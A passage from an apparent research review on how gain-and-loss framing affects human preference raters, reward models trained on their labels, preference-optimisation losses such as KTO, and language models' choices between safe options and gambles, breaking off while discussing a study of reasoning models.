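Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis drew 230 effect sizes from 136 papers and found a reliable framing effect of small to moderate size, which conventionally means a difference between groups of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. When people are almost evenly divided on a choice, that is a framing gap of roughly 8 to 20 percentage points, compared with 50 in the 1981 experiment. Even this smaller gap may be an overestimate, because Kühberger did not correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In 2014, 36 research teams repeated the disease problem and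 found the effect again, though it was distinctly smaller than in the original.

In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) reports giving a version of the problem to 1,000 American survey respondents in September and October 2020, after they had spent months hearing about similar decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents imagined running pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and chose between two ways of loosening the rules, with the same odds as in the original problem. The gap between gain and loss wording was only about 5 points and was not statistically significant.

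Other results from the same year count against the idea that people see through the wording when the problem feels real. Gaines compared his estimate with 11 others from six articles. Most were at least as large as the effect the 36 teams found, though none matched the 1981 figure. In his own survey, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 and 6 points among those who did not, but the first group had only 134 people, too few to establish that its gap was real. The wording may also have helped respondents. Gaines notes that the gain version, which described saving "200 of those 600 people", accidentally made it easier to see that both options save the same number on average.

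All these people saw only one version of the problem. Raters usually do too, because they label a prompt as the user wrote it. People who answer both versions can notice the similarity and answer consistently, as most of McKenzie and colleagues' participants did. But practice with both wordings doesn't eliminate the effect. When 43 students in Bremen made hundreds of choices about diseases, they took the gamble in 60.3% of trials with loss wording and 41.9% of trials with gain wording.

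A single description can also give both the deaths and the lives saved, as DeKay's complete versions did. A third group in Gaines's survey read that the safe option would result in 400 deaths and save 200 people, with the gamble described just as fully. This group chose the safe option more often than either of the others. Adding the missing half can therefore change people's choices, and the new rate need not fall between the old ones. Because the survey had only one complete version, it can't show whether complete descriptions worded differently would still lead to different choices.

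Raters who earn a fixed amount per task have a reason to work fast, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how haste changes framing effects. Svenson and Benson found in 1993 that a 40-second limit reduced the effect. In 2007, Igou and Bless reported a weaker effect among people who had to answer within 35 seconds than among those who had 95. The students in Bremen had far less time, and haste seemed to strengthen the effect. Their framing gap was 9.9 points with a three-second limit and 26.4 points with a one-second limit. However, they always did the three-second trials first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the increase. The results may also differ because one second leaves almost no time for calculation, while a minute or more gives people time to think about what the story implies. Raters who have to read two long responses are in a situation closer to the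 experiments with longer limits, so hurrying may not make their labels more sensitive to wording.

There is some evidence that people who are good with numbers are less affected by attribute framing, perhaps because they can easily convert one wording into the other. In 2006, Peters and colleagues asked people to judge a student described as having answered either 74% of an exam correctly or 26% incorrectly, and the wording had more influence on less numerate people.

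The results for risky choices are less clear. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, gave 108 students five problems modelled on the disease problem. Each student first rated how strongly they preferred one option to the other, then rated each option separately from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good). The framing effect on preferences between the two options did not differ significantly with numeracy. But in the separate ratings, less numerate students gave the safe option an average of 0.73 under gain wording and −0.54 under loss wording. More numerate students gave it 0.35 and −0.05, which was not a significant difference.

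Those averages cover only the three problems that had produced a clear framing effect, because Peters and Levin dropped the other two. Their less numerate group was also fairly good with numbers, answering 5 to 9 of the test's 11 questions correctly. If the pattern does hold for raters, its importance depends on the task format. Scoring one response at a time is something like rating the safe option alone, where numeracy seems to help. Comparing two responses is more like the full choice, where the benefit is uncertain.

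Professional expertise doesn't reliably prevent framing effects either. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Tversky and Kahneman discuss, 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other conditions considered surgery and radiation as treatments for lung cancer. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the effect was no smaller among the physicians. Gaines also cites Kahneman's recollection that Tversky found the framing effect in the disease problem among public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned of the inconsistency. A developer who hires doctors to label medical prompts may get better-informed labels, but shouldn't assume that wording no longer affects them.

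If raters simply chose between the wall and the pump, a rough guess from these experiments would be a gap of 10 to 25 points with ordinary, incomplete descriptions and about 10 points with complete ones. The gap in real labels could be smaller, because raters also care about accuracy, tone and length, which may matter more to them than the choice of plan. It could also be much larger if the responses describe one plan favourably and the other unfavourably.

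### What annotators' ratings show

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have spent a great deal of effort on combining people's judgements but much less on checking whether those judgements express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same annotator gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, then sorted the cases by hand.

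| Type | What the answer reflects | Example of conflicting scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No underlying preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
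| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another, so unsurprisingly every greeting ended up in that category. They also looked only at annotators who had already contradicted themselves, so the table doesn't show how common each type is in preference data as a whole.

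Ghafouri and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference, because they expect a genuine one to stay the same when an equivalent description is used. This assumes description invariance, which some people reject even after seeing both versions of a problem. Their distinction is still useful for training. An annotator who picks one response in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, if the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently, but a developer would not want a model to learn variation that follows the surface wording. Such framing effects also differ from the scores for "Hello", which seem random. Random answers tend to cancel out across many raters, while a framing effect moves answers in the same direction.

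Researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Annotators rated the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

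The averages are more informative about what would reach a reward model. They were 79.6 and 64.7 for the two reactor prompts, so the difference in wording was associated with a clear shift across the group. For another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Yet the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings largely cancelled out instead of adding a consistent bias to the data.

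None of these pairs replaces a gain with an equivalent loss. The reactor prompts differ in their technical terms, and the app prompts differ in how the user explains the request. In the third pair, one prompt is about the degrees of senior executives at Goldman Sachs and the other is about the education of its chief executive, which are arguably different questions. The annotators also rated the harm of a single prompt, so they did not compare two responses or choose between a safe option and a gamble.

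A small follow-up survey has the same limits. Its 15 participants rated two pairs of reworded prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The average shift was 17.7 points, and the difference was significant for one of the pairs. The pair that Ghafouri and colleagues give as an example is the one about finding weaknesses in an app, so it again tests a paraphrase and not a gain and a loss. (Another example in the survey changes the question to the rater, from how much they "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it, but the two questions are still favourable ones.)

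The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported spread implies average shifts of about 26 points for one pair and 10 for the other. But only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair. Even if both had moved across the whole scale, the average could hardly have shifted by 26 points, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To identify those annotators, they measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained little of the difference in consistency, so a developer couldn't easily use them to screen annotators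 in advance.

The result shows that majority labels can depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that wording caused the flips. The measure compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, so an annotator who thinks some prompts about self-harm are much worse than others may count as inconsistent even if they are right. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't explain how the 18.6% figure relates to the counts in the detailed simulation, which drew panels of five annotators. There, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

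### When many raters shift together

A rater's answers could also change with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit labels for this. It defines a rater state shift as a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-regulation during annotation. The shift becomes a confound when the label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgement of the responses. When raters who share working conditions shift together, the paper calls this correlated rater state bias. It presents this as a hypothesis and has no annotation data to test it.

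Their simplest calculation applies to framing too. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater would prefer a response under ordinary conditions. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in a shifted state, and that state changes the probability by δ, the average probability becomes

p₀ + f × δ

If 20% of labels come from raters in a state that raises their probability of choosing one response by 15 points, the average rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will make the estimate of 53% more precise but will not bring it back to 50%.

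Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it seems. Suppose that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and that the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1. A standard formula from survey research gives a design effect of 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 1,000 / 20.9 ≈ 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift of 3 points harder to estimate, but doesn't change its size. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among raters who compare model responses.

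In DeKay's standard problem, 76.2% of people chose the safe option under gain wording and 52.5% under loss wording. If raters behaved the same way and a fifth of the prompts used loss wording, about 71.5% would prefer the safe option overall (76.2 − 0.2 × 23.7). That figure depends on the mix of prompts, so it would change if users described their problems differently. The effect of loss wording in the rating guidelines could be harder to detect, because every rater would read it. If it moved all raters in the same direction, they would still agree with each other, and a developer who checked only for disagreement would miss the shift.

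Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly interested in emotional strain, and none of their five predictions concerns attitudes to risk. One prediction is that raters exposed to distressing material will increasingly favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The other four are about the resulting models, for instance that they will offer more validation before redirecting a distressed user. Testing the prediction about raters requires individual records that companies do not normally publish.

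A developer could use such records to check whether labels drift during a working session, after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. Stable labels would weaken the hypothesis. The developer could also test the influence of a rater's reference point by randomising the order of prompts. They would then check whether raters choose the response recommending the gamble more often after a run of prompts about losses than after a run about gains.

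## What a reward model learns from framed labels

A reward model scores the text of the prompt and response together, as Lambert explains, so its input includes any gain or loss wording in either of them. It doesn't include the question or guidelines given to the rater. What the model learns from a framed label therefore depends on which of these texts contained the wording that influenced the rater.

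The calculations below apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each situation. They treat the 1981 shares as if they were labels, with 72% of raters preferring the response that recommends the safe option under gain wording and 22% preferring it under loss wording. They illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of the effect in real data.

### Wording in the prompt

Suppose that a share p of raters prefer the response recommending the safe option, and that the reward model scores it d points above its rival. The average training loss for this pair is

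−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)). With the 1981 shares, d is +0.94 under gain wording and −1.27 under loss wording. Because the two prompts are different texts, a reward model can fit both differences at once, and if it does, it reproduces the reversal.

Training also pushes the model to respond to the wording. On this pair, with equal numbers of labels from each version, a model that fits the two differences separately has an average loss of 0.560. A model that satisfied description invariance would have to use a single difference for both versions, so its loss would be at least 0.691, barely below the 0.693 from random guessing.

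*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The training loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the share of labels favouring each response and the model's predicted probabilities. If some set of scores can match every share, the best-fitting model matches them all. Such scores always exist when each prompt has only two responses and neither wins every time. The proof makes no assumption about why raters chose as they did, so it applies whether the shares reflect careful judgement or a reaction to the word "die".

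The calculation assumes plenty of labels for both wordings and a model flexible enough to fit each. In practice, a developer may have only one label for a given prompt, and the model has to generalise from similar prompts. It can learn to favour caution after the word "saved" only if raters did so across many prompts. The result also depends on whether the options are described completely. With the shares from DeKay's complete descriptions, the safe option would lead by about 1.10 points under gain wording and 0.62 under loss wording, so the wording would change only how strongly the model prefers it.

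Because the formula uses only score differences, anyone testing a reward model for this effect has to compare those differences, not raw scores. If the safe option's score falls by three points when the prompt switches to deaths, that alone doesn't show a framing effect, because the gamble's score may also have fallen by three points.

When a model is supposed to grade behaviour on a fixed scale, its raw scores are the right thing to compare. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that take in images and text and score how far a recorded trajectory has progressed towards a goal. Scores of 1 and 2 count as failure, and 4 and 5 as success. The test rewords the goal while keeping the recording fixed, and counts the recordings that fail under one wording and pass under another. The rewordings are paraphrases and don't replace gains with losses, but the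 same procedure would work for rewordings that did.

### Wording that the model never reads

Some reward models receive no text. In the control tasks in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), raters compare short recordings of an agent's behaviour, and the dataset stores each recording as a list of states and actions. If someone had described the risks to the raters in words, the dataset would not include that description.

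A hypothetical warehouse robot has to move 600 fragile parcels. A slow route is certain to keep 200 intact, while a fast route has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 intact and a two-thirds chance of breaking every one. Some raters read how many parcels will survive and others read how many will break, but the developer stores only the routes and the raters' choices. Both groups' labels therefore apply to the same pair of routes, and the reward model fits their average. The table assumes that raters choose as the 1981 students did.

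| Share of labels collected with loss wording | Share preferring the slow route | Learned reward difference (slow minus fast) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | +0.94 |
| 20% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 44% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 80% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 100% | 22% | −1.27 |

The raters' attitudes and the routes are the same in every row. Only the share of each wording changes, and it determines whether the reward model scores certainty or risk higher. The trained model shows no framing effect because its input doesn't include the wording. A test that compared its scores under two descriptions would therefore find no difference, even though its scoring of risk depends on an arbitrary choice of phrasing in the instructions.

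Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They include irrational choices among its sources. They prove that a reward model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any scores.

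A Borda count measures how often a response wins, not how strongly raters prefer it. In the even mix above, suppose the 47% who prefer the slow route care a great deal about avoiding a total loss, while the 53% who prefer the fast one have only a slight preference. The fast route still gets the higher score, so a developer who wanted the route with the greater average value to the raters could end up with the wrong one.

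A developer also can't tell from the labels alone that they came from a mixture. A 47% share could come from raters who are all nearly undecided, or from one group at 72% and another at 22%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result by Qin and colleagues that researchers cannot identify hidden types of annotator from pairwise choices and need rankings of at least three responses. If we treat each wording as a type, the same limit applies to framing, unless the developer stored the wording with each label.

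This problem affects language reward models whenever the wording that influences raters is in their question or guidelines. For example, raters for one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful and honest response, while for another part they preferred responses that did not comply with harmful requests. A reward model trained on both parts does not receive the rater's instruction as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single number, and it detected the conflict between the two goals. They did not test instructions that differ only in gain and loss wording, where the disagreement could be much smaller.

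A model that receives the wording but doesn't use it is in the same position as one that never received it. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no available set of scores can match every share, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to comparisons that appear more often. If the model has to use the same score difference for both wordings, the closest fit is the average in the table. A real reward model that uses the wording on some prompts but not others would fall between a full reversal and a fixed preference.

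### Two phrases for one fact

The responses can also carry the framing. Suppose a patient asks about an operation, and the two responses are identical except that one says "90% survive" and the other says "10% die", an example of attribute framing. If 65% of raters prefer the first response (an invented figure), the fitted difference in reward is ln(65/35), or 0.62. Both responses report the same fact, so the reward model has learned to score the first one 0.62 points higher for its wording.

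That bonus could outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose raters would prefer a more thorough response 60% of the time if both responses used the same phrase, which corresponds to a score about 0.41 points higher. If the thorough response uses "10% die" and the other uses "90% survive", the thorough one scores 0.21 points lower, and the model predicts raters will choose it about 45% of the time. This assumes that the model adds the two effects together and applies the bonus outside the prompts where it learned it, but a neural network might do neither.

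Reward models learn stylistic features when those features help predict the labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference dataset, that uses surface cues which predict the chosen response in that data. Using such cues lowers the training loss. A favourable phrase that is chosen 65% of the time is the same kind of cue, although nobody has shown that this dataset contains it.

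The 0.62 points aren't an error if raters had a good reason to prefer "90% survive", for instance because a frightened patient may take it in more easily.

Existing tests of rewording may miss this kind of preference. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to the inputs of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. In one of them, a language model paraphrases the text under instructions to keep the style and leave the meaning completely unchanged. A paraphrase written this way is unlikely to replace "90% survive" with "10% die", so a reward model could give stable scores to such paraphrases and still favour "90% survive".

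### Why more labels don't help

Collecting more labels reduces random error in each of these situations. Under gain wording, the estimate of +0.94 has a standard error of about 0.22 with 100 labels and about 0.02 with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise for this version of the question, but they don't measure how raters would have answered the other version. Like the shifts in rater state that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, the effect of gain wording doesn't average out, because it pushes raters towards the safe option each time they read it.

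Framing can reverse a ranking even when every rater marks the response they prefer, whereas accidental labelling errors only shrink the reward difference unless raters are wrong more than half the time. If raters marked the wrong response by accident 10% of the time, the 72% share would fall to 67.6% and the reward difference from +0.94 to +0.74. More labels would not correct this either.

More labels would help if they came from a different source, such as the same problem in the other wording. An even mix of the two wordings still favours the risky option, giving −0.12 with the 1981 shares, because the students preferred risk under loss wording slightly more strongly than they preferred certainty under gain wording.

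### "Best thing ever" and "worst thing ever"

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a framing effect in existing reward models that differs from the effects above. The researchers tested ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

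To measure the effect of sentiment, the researchers used word lists that rate how positive or negative words are, one of them on a scale from −5 to 5. They calculated the slope of reward against sentiment separately for positive and negative words. A steeper slope means that the same difference in sentiment produces a larger difference in reward.

| Question | Steeper slope on average | Models showing it |
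|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive words | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive words | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative words | 5 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models are more sensitive to positive words when the question is positive and to negative words when it is negative, and that this mirrors human framing effects. The evidence for the effect with positive questions is fairly consistent across models. The effect with negative questions holds on average but appears in only half of the models, so a developer couldn't assume that a particular model shows it.

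The experiment tests question valence, meaning whether a question asks for something good or bad. "Love" is a sensible answer to only one of the two questions, so a reward model should score it differently for each. Description invariance doesn't apply, because the questions ask for different things. The answers also don't involve probabilities or a choice between a safe option and a gamble, so the result can't show whether these models would reverse their preference in the disease problem.

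Christian and colleagues compare their results with a human experiment that also varied the question. People choosing between an eventful holiday and a plain one tend to pick the eventful one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. Shafir found this pattern in his custody problem, but it proved unreliable when others repeated his experiments. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish among harmful responses. Testing this would require training two reward models, one on answers to each question.

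The researchers also found that common words tended to receive higher rewards. After they controlled for sentiment, this effect was still statistically significant in 2 of the 10 models for "best", 5 for "greatest" and 8 for "worst". Labels are supposed to capture which answers people prefer, regardless of how common the words in them are. The researchers suspect that the preference for common words came from the language models that developers used to build the reward models. If so, a reward model might favour "survive" over "die", or the reverse, even if no rater did.

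### What the base model contributes

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026) tests that kind of leakage directly by comparing reward models built on different base models, the language models that developers start from. The researchers used 27 positive and 27 negative versions of the one-word question to examine how ten open reward models ranked 263 words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", or with communion, such as "love" and "family".

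For positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

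These reward models came from several developers, so differences in their training data might have explained the result. The researchers therefore checked the base models, before any instruction training, and found the same pattern in the probabilities these models gave to the words. They also trained new reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset.

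In the Skywork pair, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start. It narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across the finished models, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to do so. The choice of dataset made little difference.

That threshold does not always hold. When the researchers added Qwen, a third family of base models, its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. They also found a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases too.

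These results limit what the calculations with the 1981 shares can predict, because the formula assumes that the labels alone determine a model's scores. Real training starts from a base model's existing tendencies and stops after a finite number of examples. Choices between a safe option and a gamble are probably a small part of most preference datasets, so the base model's tendencies may matter more for them than for everyday requests.

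The experiment concerns agency and communion, so it doesn't show that reward models inherit sensitivity to gain and loss wording. It does show that a framing gap in a reward model's scores isn't enough evidence to blame the raters. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the base model, a developer could train two reward models from the same base model, one on labels from gain-worded and loss-worded prompts and the other on labels balanced to remove the gap. Any difference between the two models would come from the labels, while a gap in both would point to the base model or something else in their shared training.

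### A loss shaped like prospect theory

A training method called KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, is easy to mistake for a way of teaching models human framing effects. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to train a policy on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, with no need for comparisons. Like DPO, it relies on an implicit reward inside the policy:

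r = log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)]

The loss rewards the policy according to the value

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable response

λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable response

Here z₀ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Like prospect theory's value function, σ flattens in both directions, and a larger β makes it flatten sooner. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose σ because the original power function made training numerically unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U can represent loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, which removes it. When one kind of label is more common, the recommended weights give desirable responses the same total influence as undesirable ones or somewhat more, whereas loss-averse people give more weight to losses.

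A gain in this formula is a rise in a response's probability during training, not lives saved or money won. The policy processes "200 saved" and "400 die" as ordinary text, and no term in the loss distinguishes them. The method also omits prospect theory's distortion of probabilities, on the grounds that people never see the full range of responses a model could give.

If labels followed the 1981 shares, KTO would learn opposite preferences under gain and loss wording, much as DPO would, because the labels themselves reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues convert comparisons for KTO by counting each chosen response as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable. The response recommending the safe option would then be desirable in 72% of labels under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. With default weights and a fixed reference point, the push on its implicit reward is proportional to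 the desirable share minus the undesirable share, which is 0.72 − 0.28 = +0.44 under gain wording and 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 under loss wording. Training would therefore raise that reward in the first version and lower it in the second. If 72% of raters had preferred the response under both wordings, training would raise its reward in both.

DPO has a similar shape. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO-Clip, a common reinforcement learning objective, belong to the same family of losses as KTO, a family they call human-aware losses. They found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school mathematics problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. These experiments measured the quality of responses and did not test whether a model's attitude to risk changes with the wording.

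Later work extends the analogy without changing this. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds probability distortion to DPO, KTO and a related method, but it distorts the probabilities of the model's own outputs, not the one-third chance in a gamble. Gong and colleagues adapt the KTO loss to control tasks by treating recordings marked safe as gains and those marked unsafe as losses, where "safe" means that the behaviour broke no safety constraint. A controller trained this way could still choose a gamble over a certain outcome if raters had marked the gamble as safe.

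## How language models choose between a safe option and a gamble

GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, took the gamble in the disease problem far more often when the options were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains, as Jones and Steinhardt reported in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). Most later experiments also find that wording affects what models choose, but their results differ on which models it affects, how strongly, and in which direction. Part of this disagreement is about terminology, because researchers use "framing" for several different changes to a question.

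### The same four scenarios in both wordings

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to the 1981 original, with 11,519 choices from six models released in 2024 and 2025. Its four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is one in three for the outbreak and the storm. For the fund and the wildfire, it is unknown but probably between 10% and 50%.

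Chandramouli and Gernand first worded the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses. A difference in answers between those pairs could come from the topics rather than the wording, so they added a version of each scenario with the opposite wording. In the outbreak, for example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Every model answered each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation with the two options in random order.

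The table shows how often each model chose the safe option when it read only the scenario. The last three columns give the framing gap when the model could first read "information cards" with extra facts about the options.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards (points) | Gap, up to 2 cards | Gap, up to 3 cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
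| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, as people do. Four mostly chose the safe option under gain wording and mostly gambled under loss wording, like the 1981 students. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the safe option under both wordings.

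These gaps are larger than the 23.7 points DeKay found among American adults with the same kind of description, but the human and model figures measure different things. People in a human sample have varied tastes, and many would choose the same option under either wording. A model's answers all come from one system, so a change in its preference can change most of them at once.

The size of a model's gap also depends on its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Chandramouli and Gernand used 1.0 so that repeated runs could differ. At a lower temperature, a model would give its most likely answer more often, so the gap could grow if the wording changes that answer and disappear if it doesn't.

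The exact sentences mattered too. The researchers tested two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Each version had only 60 runs per wording, so noise accounts for a few points of that variation, but far less than 50. A developer who tests a model with only one version of a problem could therefore badly misjudge how sensitive the model is to framing.

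### What reading more changes

Each scenario had seven cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had one line about the safe option and one about the gamble. The model read the scenario and the card names, chose which cards to open, read them and answered A or B. It nearly always opened as many cards as the limit allowed.

Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none, and Qwen3's fell from 69 points to 2. Adding more cards did not always narrow the gap further, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four, slightly above its gap with no cards. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to treat a gap as practically small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only Qwen3 with two cards and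 GPT-4.1 with four met that standard.

The drop between no cards and two cards is hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. The model answered straight away when there were no cards, but otherwise it had to name the cards in one reply before choosing in the next. This change in format might affect its answer whatever the cards contain. The comparison between two and four cards does not have this problem, since the format is the same.

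The cards also mostly favour the safe option. For example, the gamble in the outbreak takes effect two weeks later, has unknown side effects and exposes all 600 people. The worst-case card for the wildfire describes the loss of all 600 hectares as "likely". Models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so the cards could hardly raise that share. They could raise the share under loss wording, which would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

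Gemini's gap may have fallen from 27 points to 7 mainly because the cards made it more cautious overall. Chandramouli and Gernand also estimated the effect of wording in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures differences in reward. Loss wording lowered Gemini's log-odds of preferring the safe option by about 2.1, both without cards and with four. A shift of that size would reduce a share of 90% to 52%, but a share of 99% only to 92%. The estimate with four cards is imprecise (the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.4), so Gemini could still have become somewhat less sensitive to wording.

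The cards may also have reduced the gap by completing the description of the safe option, which is incomplete in these scenarios, as it is in the disease problem. For example, the worst-case card for the outbreak adds that 400 people are not saved. Models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs when they could open three or four cards. Completing the description reduced the gap among DeKay's participants. To test whether it did so here, researchers would have to complete the description of the safe option without adding any reasons to prefer it.

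Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions about gains and 49% of decisions about losses. When they had opened all four, the shares were 67% and 61%. This pattern resembles the models' results, but it doesn't show that reading more made the students less sensitive to wording, because each topic had only one wording, the losses always came last, and students decided how much to read.

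### Reasoning models and the switch from winning to losing

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly, leaving out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cited *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. It reports that gain or loss framing barely affects reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but strongly affects conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, even more than it affects people.

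The appendix to their article shows that the experiment tested the reflection effect, not framing. It used three pairs of options involving money, each in a winning and a losing version. In one pair, the winning version offers a certain gain of 3,500 or an 80% chance of winning 5,000. The losing version offers a certain loss of 3,500 or an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The two versions therefore differ in their outcomes and not just in their wording.

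Their measure of consistency fits this reading. For one pair of questions it is

1 − |g − (1 − l)|

where g is the share choosing a given option in the winning version and l is the share choosing the same option in the losing version. The score is highest when the choices switch. The table applies it to the pair with the certain 3,500.

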